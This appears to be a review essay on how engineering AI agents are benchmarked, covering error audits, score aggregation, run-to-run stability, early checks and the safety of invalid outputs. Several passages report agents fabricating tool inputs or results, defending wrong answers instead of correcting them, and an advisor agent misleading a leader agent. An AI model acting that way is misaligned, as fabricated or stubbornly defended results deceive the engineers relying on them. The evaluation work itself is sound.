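The researchers calculated the reference answers from the same software. If the software misclassified a weld, the reference contained the same mistake, so any difference had to come from how the agent used the tools. They tested six models in July 2026, all of them older than the leading models at the end of that year. For the audit, each model attempted four tasks three times, which made 72 attempts. Fifteen failed, and the researchers replayed the log of each one to find the cause:

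- In 10, the agent never obtained a value it needed.
- In 4, it had the values but applied the rule to them incorrectly.
- In 1, it called a tool with invented inputs.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini accounted for 13 of the 15 failures. In nine of those 13, the agent loaded all eight welds in a row before reading anything. The software kept only the last weld loaded, so every later reading described that weld, and the agent then named the first weld in the list. GPT-4.1 gave this answer on all three attempts at the question about the first tool that was not new. The answer is a real weld number in the right format, so a reader has to check the log to see that the agent never classified most of the welds.

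The failure with invented inputs came from o4-mini, which passed made-up sensor values in seven of its eight calls to a tool that takes no inputs. The software rejected all seven calls with error messages, but the agent still gave an answer.

Ajenifujah and colleagues later found that the way the agent called its tools was a major cause of GPT-4.1's failures. In an October 2026 test, the model answered 25 of 60 questions correctly with the default setting, which allows several tool calls at once, and all 60 when limited to one call at a time. It could apply the rules but made procedural errors when it loaded several welds together.

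The audit's validity is limited because the researchers replayed only the failures. On one of the four tasks, the correct answer was the first weld in the list, so an agent that took the same shortcut there would have been marked correct, and nobody would have examined its log. A similar audit of a foundation-design agent should therefore include a random sample of its correct answers.

Tool logs show decisions that appear in a tool call, such as which load the agent entered, but not formulas that the model applies in its own text. Youwai and colleagues' agents did their calculations in text, so their tool logs would show little besides web searches.

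### Calculation slips or conceptual errors

Two studies appear to disagree about why models fail at engineering problems. For EngTrace, three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-20b. They chose the first cause that applied from a list that began with invented facts and ended with calculation errors. An answer therefore counted as a calculation error only if its setup, formula, units and signs were right. Even so, calculation errors accounted for most of the wrong answers from the first three models and were the largest category for gpt-oss-20b.

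*Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) found almost the opposite on its benchmark, EngDesign. Its researchers labelled the failures of three 2025 models and allowed several labels for each failure. Calculation errors made up 6.2 percent of the labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7.0 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.0 percent for o4-mini. The most common problems were missing engineering knowledge (31 percent of the labels for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and designs that broke a stated limit (36 percent). Other problems included invented content and textbook solutions that the model had not adapted to the task.

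The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. One EngTrace question asks for the viscosity of a gas and gives the equation and the values to put into it, so the model can get little wrong except the arithmetic. EngDesign has 101 open-ended design tasks, such as designing a controller that keeps a tank at the right temperature while meeting several performance requirements. Many designs could meet the requirements, and a simulation or script tests the one the model proposes. The model has to choose an approach and balance competing requirements, so it has more ways to make a conceptual error. In EngTrace, conceptual errors were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

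The two error analyses also used different settings and had no models in common, and the models in EngDesign are older. The wrong answers that the EngTrace experts read came from GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B running without a separate reasoning stage. When Gull and colleagues turned reasoning on, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 0.852 to 0.969 and Gemma 4 26B's rose from 0.872 to 0.942. The experts did not classify the errors that remained, so the proportion of slips may differ when these models use reasoning.

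The labels are not equivalent. "Broke a stated limit" describes a result that a calculation error could have caused, so the EngDesign figures may understate the role of arithmetic.

In TPS-CalcBench, Zheng and colleagues tested this more directly by giving two models either a calculator or a sheet of common formulas. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubric score rose by 2.7 points with the calculator and 5.0 with the formulas, which suggests that it had more trouble choosing formulas than doing arithmetic. GPT-5.2 gained 2.1 and 2.3 points, a negligible difference when the scores are uncertain by 3 to 5 points. GPT-5.2's numerical accuracy improved more with the calculator, which raised the share of answers within 1 percent of the reference from 52.4 to 57.1 percent. The formula sheet raised it to 54.8 percent.

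Zheng and colleagues conclude that formula choice is the main weakness, but their results support this more strongly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 than for GPT-5.2. A team could run the same comparison on its own problems to find out whether its agent needs a calculator or better engineering guidance.

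## How a single score hides failures

Developers often sum up an agent's test results in a single score. If that score combines marks for different qualities, good marks for some can offset a fatal fault in another. If it is an average over repeated runs, it does not show which problems the agent solves only some of the time. If it comes from an early check, such as whether the agent's code runs, the finished work may still be wrong.

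### Good marks can offset a fatal fault

Marks can offset each other in the foundation-design test that Youwai and colleagues released in June 2025. It has 27 problems, 15 on shallow foundations such as footings and 12 on piles, long columns that carry a building's load deep into the ground. The researchers tried ten arrangements and ran each problem three times. Four arrangements used a single model (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 4 Turbo or Grok 3), and the other six used Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3 in one of three teams of agents. Only the team that the researchers recommend has a router, which sorts each problem by type and passes it to an agent with instructions for that type.

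The marking rubric has four criteria:

- accurate calculations
- correct reasoning
- handling of complex scenarios
- consistent, structured output

Each of the four criteria is scored 2, 1, 0.5 or 0, so the maximum is 8. The published grades fit a simple sum of the four marks, as a percentage of 8.

Suppose an agent sets up the footing problem correctly but misplaces the decimal point at the end, and reports a width of 0.379 m in a clear, well-organized reply. It could earn nothing for accuracy and full marks for everything else, for a total of 6/8, or 75 percent. An agent that gives the correct width of 3.79 m but loses one point for untidy layout and another for its handling of an unusual case also gets 75 percent.

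Youwai and colleagues say they recorded numerical accuracy, format consistency, method validity and the frequency of invalid outputs. Those measures would distinguish the two agents, but the preprint's tables give only one grade for each type of task. Of the 90 grades, 16 are exactly 75 percent, or 6 points out of 8. Four marks can add up to 6 only as 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 or 2 + 2 + 1 + 1, so each of those grades could mean one complete failure or two minor flaws.

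The grades also don't show how much the results varied. Each grade covers about nine runs, three for each of about three problems. If each grade were an average of nine totals, it could fall on any multiple of about 0.7 percent, but all 90 grades are multiples of 6.25 percent, which is half a point out of 8. The graders therefore seem to have given one set of four marks for all nine runs. An empty reply in one run might have lowered the total by a point or not at all, so a reader cannot work out the invalid-output rate from the tables.

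In the main result, the router team with Grok 3 averaged 95.00 percent on shallow foundations and 90.63 percent on piles, compared with 86.25 and 87.50 percent for Grok 3 alone. The difference is 3.5 points out of 40 on shallow foundations and one point out of 32 on piles. All 3.5 points came from two types of task, settlement (how far a foundation sinks) and factor of safety. The grades do not show whether the team calculated better, explained its reasoning better or laid out its answers better.

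Averaging over types of task also lets high marks offset low ones. On shallow foundations, one of the teams without a router, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 72.50 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone averaged 71.25 percent. The team got full marks for settlement and the factor of safety but only half marks for bearing capacity. The model alone got 75 percent for bearing capacity, so it would be the better choice for an engineer who needs that calculation, despite its lower average.

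#### A separate chart of accuracy

The preprint also has a chart of numerical accuracy, calculated from the mean absolute percentage error. On "load analysis", some arrangements reached the maximum score and others scored 0. The closest task type in the tables is the allowable load on a shallow foundation.

| Arrangement | Accuracy, load analysis | Grade, allowable load |
|---|---|---|
| Router team with Grok 3 | Maximum | 87.5% |
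| Grok 3 alone | Maximum | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Maximum | 87.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 62.5% |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 0% | 56.25% |
| Grok 3 in the other two teams | 0% | 56.25% |

The two categories may not cover the same problems. If they do, arrangements with a measured accuracy of 0 still earned more than half the marks. The rubric allows this because 62.5 percent is 5 of 8 points, which a reply can earn as 2 + 2 + 1 + 0. An accuracy of 0 may not mean that every answer was wrong, since one answer in the wrong unit can dominate a mean percentage error. In either case, readers can't detect the problem from the 62.5 percent grade alone.

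In *Large language model-based multi-agent systems for automated foundation design*, the journal version of the study, Youwai, Phim and colleagues (2026) call the results preliminary and ask for tests on larger and more varied datasets. The abstract repeats the averages of 95.00 and 90.63 percent but gives no separate figures for the four measures.

#### Whether a fatal fault lowers the other marks

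A defender of summed scores could reply that the marks are usually correlated. An agent that gets the number badly wrong will probably reason badly too, so its total will still be low.

*EngiAgent* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports results that can be used to test whether a single score hides failures. The researchers gave several systems 53 open-ended engineering problems, such as scheduling electricity storage for a community. They counted a solution as feasible only if it used the data in the problem and met every stated constraint. They checked this numerically and asked human experts to confirm the result. They also scored the written work from 0 to 10 on four qualities: extracting information, applying specialist knowledge, balancing several objectives and handling uncertainty.

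The table shows three systems running on DeepSeek-V3, an older model. EngiAgent is Zhou and colleagues' own system. Other researchers built MM-Agent for mathematical modelling and DS-Agent for data science.

| System | Average score out of 10 | Problems with a numerical solution | Problems with a feasible solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Agent | 8.12 | 6 of 53 | 3 of 53 |
| EngiAgent | 7.24 | 42 of 53 | 40 of 53 |
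| DS-Agent | 6.76 | 41 of 53 | 15 of 53 |

MM-Agent had the highest average score but the fewest feasible solutions. Its three feasible solutions averaged 8.34, which implies an average of about 8.1 for the other 50. The gap was wider in some other tests, such as EngiAgent with GPT-4o, where feasible solutions averaged 8.1 and the rest about 7.0. Feasible solutions tended to score higher, but not by enough for a low total score to identify an unusable solution.

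Adding feasibility as a fifth quality, scored as either 10 or 0, would put EngiAgent ahead of MM-Agent by about 7.3 to 6.6. But MM-Agent would still get about two-thirds of the marks, even though 50 of its 53 solutions could not be used. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered the problems directly without an agent system, averaged 5.39 despite giving no numerical solution to any of them.

MM-Agent and DS-Agent were not designed for this work, so these results are a poor guide to how good the systems are. They are better evidence that convincing text raised the scores whether or not the solution could work.

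### Averages hide problems that fail some of the time

As with format failures, an agent's failed runs can all come from one problem or be spread over many, and the average success rate is the same either way. An engineer can learn not to give the agent a problem it always fails, but if the failures are spread out, any result might be wrong.

Qin and colleagues separate the two with a measure called stable success. Their benchmark, StructureClaw-Bench, includes 50 standard analysis problems on structures such as steel frames, trusses and continuous beams. Nine models attempted each problem three times, and a run succeeded only if it passed every required check. A problem counts as a stable success if all three of a model's runs succeed.

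If every problem had the same chance of success, equal to the average success rate p, and the runs were independent, the chance of three successes in a row would be p³. The table compares p³ with the results for nine models, all older than the leading ones of late 2026.

| Model | Average success | Stable success | p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 97.3% | 92% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 86% | 76% |
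| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.3% | 78% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 70% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 78% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.3% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78.0% | 58% | 47% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 50.0% | 18% | 13% |

In practice, some problems are harder than others. If problem i has its own chance of success pᵢ, the expected stable share is the average of the pᵢ³, which is never less than p³, the cube of the average. For example, an agent that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half has an average of 50 percent and a p³ of 12.5 percent, but a stable share of 50 percent. Failures are therefore scattered across the problems if the stable share is close to p³, and recur on the same problems if it is well above p³.

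Gemini 3.5 Flash has a better average than Claude Opus 4.8 but a lower stable success. Gemini failed 17 of its 150 runs, and those failures were spread across 15 problems. It failed at most one of them all three times. Claude failed 20 runs, but on only 11 problems.

The difference between these two models is only four problems, so it could be due to chance. It also did not hold in a second set of 50 problems, which tested how agents handle missing or contradictory information. There, both models averaged 84.7 percent, and Gemini was slightly ahead on stable success, 74 percent to 72. The evidence from all nine models together is stronger. On the standard problems, they failed 17 percent of runs, but a model failed at least once on 33 percent of the problems it attempted.

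Claude Opus 4.8 also produced the most repeatable result in the study. When the researchers switched off most of the specialist guidance, its average success and its stable success were both 40.0 percent, because it solved the same 20 problems on every run and never solved the other 30. For that average, p³ is about 6 percent.

Readers need to know the share of problems that an agent fails in every run, as well as its stable success rate. On the problems with missing or contradictory information, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both had a stable success rate of 74 percent, but GPT-5.5 failed all three runs on 14 percent of the problems and Gemini on 6 percent.

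Some researchers instead report the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts, called pass@3 when there are three. Gemini 3.5 Flash would score at least 98 percent on the standard problems by this measure. The same 150 runs can therefore give a score of 70, 88.7 or at least 98 percent. Qin and colleagues leave out pass@3 because it rewards retrying, and they wanted to measure what happens when the user tries only once.

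#### More runs of fewer problems

Three runs are too few to show that an agent solves a problem reliably. An agent that fails a problem 20 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of passing three runs in a row (0.8³). The chance falls to 11 percent for ten runs and practically zero for 500.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, ran each problem 500 times. They asked Llama-3.3 70B, a 2024 model, for the forces at the two supports of a 10 m beam, and moved the load along the beam in steps of 1 m. With one point load on a beam supported at both ends, the model was right in 87.1 percent of runs on average. But its success rate dropped sharply when the load was directly over a support, which should be the easiest case because that support carries the whole load. In one of these replies, the model treated the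 load as shared equally between the two supports.

The variation was greater for a beam that extends beyond one of its supports. With a point load on the overhanging part and a load spread along the whole beam, the success rate fell below 10 percent. An engineer designing a balcony could not have seen this failure in an average over all the load positions.

Liu and colleagues summarize how much the success rate varies across load positions with a robustness score, 1/(1 + σ/R). Here R is the average success rate over the positions and σ is the standard deviation. An agent with the same success rate at every position scores 1. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time at nine positions and 10 percent at the tenth scores about 0.77. Readers can tell from this score that the success rate varies, but they need the separate results to find the bad position.

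The researchers then had the model write code for a structural analysis program instead of calculating the forces itself. The success rate rose above 99 percent on all eight beam problems and hardly varied with the load's position. The remaining errors still had a pattern. In some runs the agent added a support at the free end of an overhanging beam, which changes the structure.

Accuracy on structural frames was similarly uneven. In *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a team of five agents running on Llama-3.3 70B ten times on each of 20 frames. The frames were three or five bays wide, a bay being the space between two lines of columns, and the number of storeys varied from bay to bay. The team averaged 91 percent accuracy, but this combined correct answers on every run of the three-bay frames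 with only 60 percent accuracy on one five-bay frame.

A redesigned team did much better on the same frames. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, report that it was right on all ten runs for 18 frames and on nine of ten for the other two. It used gpt-oss-120b for planning and geometry and a version of Llama-3.3 70B for handling loads and writing code. The researchers also tried the new design with a single model throughout:

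- With gpt-oss-120b, the average was 90 percent, but one frame succeeded in only 40 percent of runs and another in 60 percent.
- With Llama-3.3 70B, the average was 79 percent. Three of the frames failed on all ten runs, so the other 17 must have averaged about 93 percent.

The average of 79 percent therefore describes the second version poorly, because it is too low for most of the frames and far too high for the three that always failed.

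#### Different versions of the same problem

Gull and colleagues report another measure of consistency, the share of EngTrace templates that a model solves on all 15 versions. Each model answers every version only once, so both changed inputs and random slips can lower this share.

GPT-5.4 mini and Muse Glimmer 30B both have an overall score of 0.969, but Muse Glimmer solved all 15 versions of 80.7 percent of the templates, while GPT-5.4 mini did so for 72.0 percent. If errors fell at random, a model with that score would solve all 15 versions of about 62 percent of the templates (0.969¹⁵), so both models' errors cluster on particular templates. GLM-5.3, which lost its place in the ranking because of empty replies, has a lower overall score of 0.950 but solved all 15 versions of 81.3 percent of the templates.

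The weakest model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.808 and solved all 15 versions of 31 percent of the templates. If its errors were random, it would have done so for only about 4 percent. Each model failed every version of at most five of the 150 templates. The models differ mainly in how consistently they solve types of problems that they can sometimes solve.

#### When the average is the right figure

For an engineer who runs an agent once on each job, the average success rate is arguably the figure that matters. If the agent succeeds in 87 percent of runs, about 13 jobs in 100 will fail, however the failures are distributed.

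A benchmark's average score indicates how often an engineer's jobs will succeed if those jobs are a similar mix to the benchmark's. A firm that designs mostly one kind of structure might find that nearly all its jobs succeed, or nearly all fail. The average also doesn't show which results to check. If the failures are concentrated on overhanging beams, an engineer can check those and spend less time on the rest, but if they are scattered, the engineer has to check everything.

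### Passing an early check is not finishing the job

In a structural analysis, an agent has to interpret the request, build a model of the structure, run a solver on the model and report the results. A test that stops after an early stage can make the agent look much better than it is.

Qin and colleagues measured how many runs got through each stage. In one part of the test, they restricted the agents to general guidance on structures and on the requested type of analysis. The nine models made 1,350 runs in this mode:

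- In 87.0 percent, the agent produced a structural model.
- In 25.0 percent, the model matched the reference, including its joints, members, supports and loads.
- In 22.0 percent, the run passed every required check, including agreement with the reference results.

Counting the models produced would give these agents a score of 87 percent, four times their success rate. In about 840 runs, the agent modelled the wrong structure or got details of the right one wrong. A solver can often analyse such a model without reporting an error.

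Checking the contents of the model is a good guide to the final result, unlike checking only that a model exists. In the restricted mode, 88 percent of the runs that matched the reference model went on to pass everything. With the full specialist guidance, 84.1 percent of runs matched the reference model and 82.9 percent passed everything, so nearly every matching run succeeded.

Ranking agents by an early check can also put them in the wrong order. In a third part of the benchmark, agents had to rebuild a structure from an image or a drawing file. GPT-5.5 was the best at recognizing the type of structure, at 97.9 percent, but completed only 63.3 percent of the runs successfully. Gemini 3.5 Flash recognized the type less often, at 89.4 percent, but successfully completed 76.7 percent of the runs.

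#### Code that runs and solutions that work

A common early check for agents that write code is whether the code runs. In the 2025 frame study, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 200 scripts without the team of agents. Of these, 88.5 percent ran without an error, but only 37 percent were correct. Its success rate on individual frames ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Typical faults were a missing joint, a member connecting non-adjacent bays, and an extra storey.

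Geng and colleagues also tried using one agent instead of two for the geometry and the code. It wrote ten scripts each for three of the frames. All 30 ran, but none described the right frame, so the agent's accuracy was 0 percent. GPT-4o also scored 0 percent on those frames, but because its scripts crashed. The score does not distinguish obvious failures from ones an engineer could miss.

Zhou and colleagues check early in their test whether a system produces a numerical solution. With GPT-4o, DS-Agent produced one for 33 of the 53 problems, but only three of those solutions were feasible. Most of the others did not match the problem's data or broke a constraint. Changing the data can make a hard problem solvable, but the solution then answers a different problem. EngiAgent, which checks its formulation before solving it, produced 35 numerical solutions with the same model, and 34 were feasible.

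DS-Agent and EngiAgent have similar numerical rates, at 62 and 66 percent, but their feasible rates are 6 and 64 percent. EngiAgent's numerical solutions were nearly always usable, while DS-Agent's rarely were. Because an early check can predict more for some systems than for others, using it to compare systems is especially risky.

Early checks are still useful. They usually take little effort, and a run that fails a necessary check cannot succeed, so the pass rate is an upper limit on the success rate. If an agent has an 87 percent chance of producing a model, at least 13 percent of runs will fail. It is a mistake to treat 87 percent as an estimate of the success rate, because a run that produces a model can still fail.

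### The case for a single score

#### Choosing between agents

A firm choosing one agent for a job has to rank the candidates, and a single score gives one ranking, where several measures may give conflicting ones.

A firm can rank agents without letting good marks offset bad ones. It can set a minimum for each quality the work requires, reject agents that miss any minimum, and rank the rest by end-to-end success. Often the measures will agree anyway. On the standard StructureClaw problems, for example, GLM-5.2 came first on both average and stable success.

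When the measures rank agents differently, the choice depends on how the firm works. A firm that checks every result may prefer Gemini 3.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4.8 on those problems, because it would have slightly fewer runs to reject. A firm that tries an agent on a typical job and then relies on it for similar jobs may prefer Claude. A weighted sum makes sense when the weights reflect what each failure would cost that firm. Publishing the measures separately, rather than only as a total, lets each firm choose its own weights.

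#### Harmless deviations

End-to-end success multiplies the marks for all required checks, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a single fail makes the score 0 and passes elsewhere cannot offset it. The drawback is that a harmless deviation has the same effect as a dangerous one. For instance, an agent might split one long beam into two connected members. The calculated forces could be the same, but the model would not match the reference member for member.

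An end-to-end score also depends on the number of checks. An agent that passes each of ten independent checks 98 percent of the time passes all ten in only 82 percent of runs. End-to-end scores from benchmarks with different checks are therefore not comparable.

This objection may partly apply to the StructureClaw results. The specialist guidance raised end-to-end success from 22.0 to 82.9 percent. It includes advice on how to build each type of structure and what the model should contain, so it may also have led agents to arrange their models the way the references do. Part of the gain could come from matching the benchmark's conventions. Qin and colleagues list strict matching among the study's limits, and they attribute the gain to the whole set of changes without separating the causes.

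Checking how often the strict rule is wrong is better than giving partial credit. Gull and colleagues asked experts to read a sample of replies their program had scored. The experts disputed 6 of 166 "correct" verdicts (about 4 percent) and 11 of 86 "incorrect" ones (about 13 percent). A similar review of a sample of failed StructureClaw runs would show how many an engineer would have accepted. It also helps to require only the checks whose failure would make the result unusable, and to publish the pass rate for each.

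#### Picking the best figure

When agents are scored on several measures, a developer can advertise the most flattering one. In the DeepSeek-V3 results, MM-Agent's developers could cite the highest score for written work, and DS-Agent's could cite numerical solutions to 77 percent of the problems. Both figures are accurate but misleading without the number of feasible solutions. With enough measures, almost any agent will come first on one by chance.

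A developer who reports only one score can still choose the most favourable one. For example, a developer could summarize Gemini 3.5 Flash's 150 standard runs as 70 percent or as at least 98 percent. A stronger safeguard is to name the main measure, the tolerance and the required checks before the test, then publish all the results. Publishing the outcome of every run lets readers calculate the other figures themselves.

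### What a report should state

The table lists the minimum that a reader needs to judge an engineering agent. Each percentage should come with the counts behind it.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Setup | Model and version, test date, tools, and limits on length and steps |
| Runs | Number of problems, runs per problem, retries and any runs left out |
| Invalid outputs | Share of all attempted runs, with causes |
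| Format | Share of runs that meet the schema without repair |
| Numerical accuracy | Tolerance, share of runs within it, and the largest error on the unsafe side |
| Method | Who or what checked it, and the share of runs with a valid method, including runs with correct answers |
| End-to-end success | The required checks, the pass rate for each, and the share of runs that pass them all |
| Stability | Share of problems solved on every run, on some runs and on none |

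## Whether invalid outputs are a safety matter

A missing answer may be the safest kind of failure when an agent sizes foundations. If the agent returns no width for a footing, nobody can build from its answer, whereas a plausible but undersized width of 2.83 m can end up in the drawings. A high invalid-output rate may therefore not be a safety warning, even though it makes the agent seem a poor choice for the task.

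### The case that a missing answer is harmless

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that frequent harmless errors can make a system less reliable without creating a hazard. If an agent gives no answer to one problem in ten and an engineer does those calculations by hand, the firm loses time but the buildings are no less safe. Safety-critical industries therefore consider how bad a failure is as well as how often it happens. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), aviation certification classifies failures from minor to catastrophic and sets lower target probabilities for more severe ones.

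Zheng and colleagues apply this reasoning to heat shields. They argue that a model that gives a plausible but physically unjustified answer is more dangerous than one that refuses to answer, because nothing alerts the engineer to the problem. Their benchmark does not test this claim directly, but work on simulation agents shows why such silent errors (well-formed but wrong outputs that give no warning) are hard to catch.

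*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes a time step of 3 femtoseconds that corrupted a simulation's thermodynamics without crashing it. Someone would have to read the simulation script to find the mistake. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes setups in which every part is permitted but the combination is wrong, such as a material assigned to the wrong region. Asking the agent to explain itself may not help. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of simulations that combine several kinds of physics, agents defended wrong results with detailed and consistent arguments, and when questioned further, they offered more justification instead of correcting the results.

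### Detected and undetected failures

Engineers who design protective systems have terms for this difference. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency or stop a train automatically. According to Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*, the standard classifies a failure as dangerous if it could put the system in a hazardous state or stop it from doing its job, and as safe otherwise. A failure is detected if diagnostic tests or normal operation reveal it. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates* also counts detection by an operator, for example during a physical inspection, so an engineer's review can reasonably count too.

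The table applies these categories to an agent's results. The standard was not written for design calculations, so this is an analogy.

| Result of a run | Category |
|---|---|
| No footing width, and an engineer notices and does the calculation | Safe, detected |
| A width of 4.75 m when 3.79 m is enough | Safe, often undetected |
| A width of 2.83 m, which a reviewer rejects | Dangerous, detected |
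| A width of 2.83 m, which nobody questions | Dangerous, undetected |
| No result when a protective action depends on it | Dangerous, even if detected |

The first and last rows are both invalid outputs. Whether an invalid output is dangerous depends on what happens next, which the invalid-output rate does not measure.

IEC 61508 also has measures for how well a system detects its failures. With λ for a failure rate, D for dangerous, S for safe and DD for dangerous but detected, they are

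- diagnostic coverage = λ_DD / λ_D
- safe failure fraction = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_D)

Suppose an agent makes 30 dangerous errors in 1,000 runs and reviewers catch 24. The diagnostic coverage is 24/30, or 80 percent. If there are no other failures, the safe failure fraction is also 80 percent. Suppose a second agent makes the same 30 errors and also returns 270 harmless invalid outputs. Its safe failure fraction is (270 + 24)/300, or 98 percent, but reviewers still miss six dangerous errors. For an agent, the number of undetected dangerous errors per 1,000 runs is therefore more informative than their share of all failures.

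#### Counting misled agents and undecided ones

A study from Hamburg shows how a test can keep wrong answers separate from missing ones. Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, had a leader agent work on problems such as the pressure loss in a pipe or the deflection of a beam while an advisor agent tried to mislead it. They classified each trial in one of three ways:

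- misled, if the leader's final answer matched the wrong suggestion
- rejected, if the leader gave a different final answer
- no decision, if the leader reached no final answer within five rounds

In the main pipe test with GPT-4o mini, an older model, about 43 percent of trials were misled, 47 percent rejected and 10 percent undecided. An accuracy score would count the misled and undecided trials as equally wrong, although only the misled ones produced a number that someone might use.

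The three categories do not show how many answers were correct. In the same test, GPT-4o was never misled but was correct only 62 percent of the time. A leader can reject the advisor's wrong answer and still make a different mistake, so a safety count should also split the rejected trials into right and wrong answers.

### Where the comparison with hardware fails

The categories suit agents better than the failure rates do. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that hardware safety methods rely on knowing what each part should do and roughly how often it fails at random, measured, for example, by the average time before it breaks down. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design. Khlaaf concludes that methods built for random failures are unsuitable for AI systems.

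Language-model agents vary from run to run, but many of their errors are systematic. In Youwai and colleagues' printed formula for footing area, the wind moment cancels out, so the formula would give too small a footing whenever the moment was large enough. A second copy of the agent would be a poor safeguard because it could use the same formula. Rausand similarly counts layers of protection as independent only if they have no potential for common-cause failure.

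According to Zhao, a simple estimate of failure probability requires that the test problems be independent draws from the same mix as the future work, that the system stay the same, and that the method for identifying failures be accurate. Each condition is doubtful for an engineering agent. A firm's next project may be unlike the benchmark, the company that runs the model may update it, and scoring programs sometimes reject correct answers.

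Researchers sometimes treat systematic errors as random. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) assigns a constant failure probability to a component that detects signs in images. The component always responds to the same image in the same way, but the paper treats its failures as random because the images arrive at random. This is reasonable if the test images resemble those in use. It would be harder to defend if a firm tested an agent on ordinary beams and then used it for a building with many overhanging ones, since all the errors could occur in that one project.

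### Two agents and 1,000 runs

Suppose a firm tests two agents on the same 1,000 problems. Agent A gives 950 correct answers and 50 invalid outputs. Agent B gives 970 correct answers and 30 silent errors. Agent B is more accurate, at 97 percent to Agent A's 95 percent.

Assume that engineers notice all of A's invalid outputs and redo those calculations correctly. No wrong designs then come from A. The number from B depends on c, the share of silent errors that reviewers catch:

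wrong designs that pass = 30 × (1 − c)

Even if reviewers catch 90 percent, three wrong designs pass.

A's advantage has a price, because engineers have to redo 50 calculations. With B, they redo only the 30c calculations that reviewers reject. Let r be the cost of redoing one calculation and L the average cost of a wrong design that passes. If reviewing costs the same for both agents, A is the more expensive choice when

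50r > 30c × r + 30(1 − c) × L

Solving for L/r gives the point at which the two agents cost the same:

L/r = (5 − 3c) / (3(1 − c))

| Share of silent errors caught | Wrong designs that pass with B | A costs more if a wrong design costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 1.7 times a redone calculation |
| 50% | 15 | 2.3 times |
| 80% | 6 | 4.3 times |
| 90% | 3 | 7.7 times |
| 99% | 0.3 | 68 times |

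If redoing a calculation takes four hours and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, A is worth the extra work when a wrong design costs more than about 31 hours of an engineer's time. B could be the better choice for rough early estimates that someone will recalculate later. It is unlikely to be better for a footing, because correcting one after the concrete has set would usually cost far more than that.

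If a wrong design costs far more than a redone calculation, A could be much less reliable and still be the better choice. If it costs 100 times as much and reviewers catch 90 percent of B's errors, B costs as much as 327 redone calculations, so A could fail to answer almost a third of the problems before it cost more.

#### How the assumptions affect the result

Engineers also make mistakes when they redo calculations, but A's advantage doesn't depend on their getting every one right. If they get a share h of A's 50 wrong, and reviewers catch these at the same rate c as B's errors, then 50h(1 − c) wrong designs pass. That is fewer than B's 30(1 − c) as long as h is below 60 percent.

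Some of B's errors will probably be conservative. If half of the 30 are conservative, only 15 are dangerous. This lowers L, the average loss from an error, and makes B more attractive.

Review time may also differ. B's errors look like its correct answers, so reviewers have to check all 1,000 results. At 15 minutes each, this takes 250 hours, while redoing A's 50 invalid calculations at four hours each takes 200. If the firm knew that A made no silent errors, it could skip the review of A's results. But 950 valid answers without an error show only that the error rate is probably below about 0.3 percent, even if the runs are independent, so skipping the review would be risky with A too.

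#### A similar choice between real models

Real models usually produce both kinds of failure. Two of the models in Zheng and colleagues' results differ in much the same way as A and B. The published figures count missing answers as wrong, so we separate missing answers from wrong ones here.

| Result on 420 problems | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the reference | 71.2% | 76.4% |
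| No usable answer | 12.4% | 0% |
| An answer at least 10% off | 16.4% | 23.6% |

GLM-5 was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3.1, but it also gave more wrong numbers, about 99 compared with 69. DeepSeek-V3.1 left about 52 problems unanswered. If nobody reviewed the answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 would be the better choice whenever a wrong number was more than about 1.7 times as bad as a missing one.

DeepSeek-V3.1 may have given fewer wrong numbers partly because it did not answer some of the hardest problems. Not answering still protects a user from wrong numbers, but it does not show that the model calculates better. The table doesn't separate conservative errors from dangerous ones, and an engineer would notice some of the larger errors. The comparison also covers only two models, both older than the leading ones of late 2026.

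### How an invalid output can lead to harm

The example assumes that someone notices every invalid output and replaces it with a sound calculation. This does not always happen, which is the argument for treating invalid outputs as a safety matter.

#### The agent fills the gap

An agent may call several tools before it answers, and any of those calls can fail. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 percent of runs with a tool fault, and in 6 to 26 percent they confidently gave a result they had never obtained. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool refused a request, agents tended to report the failure, but when it returned partial data, they fabricated results in up to 38 percent of runs.

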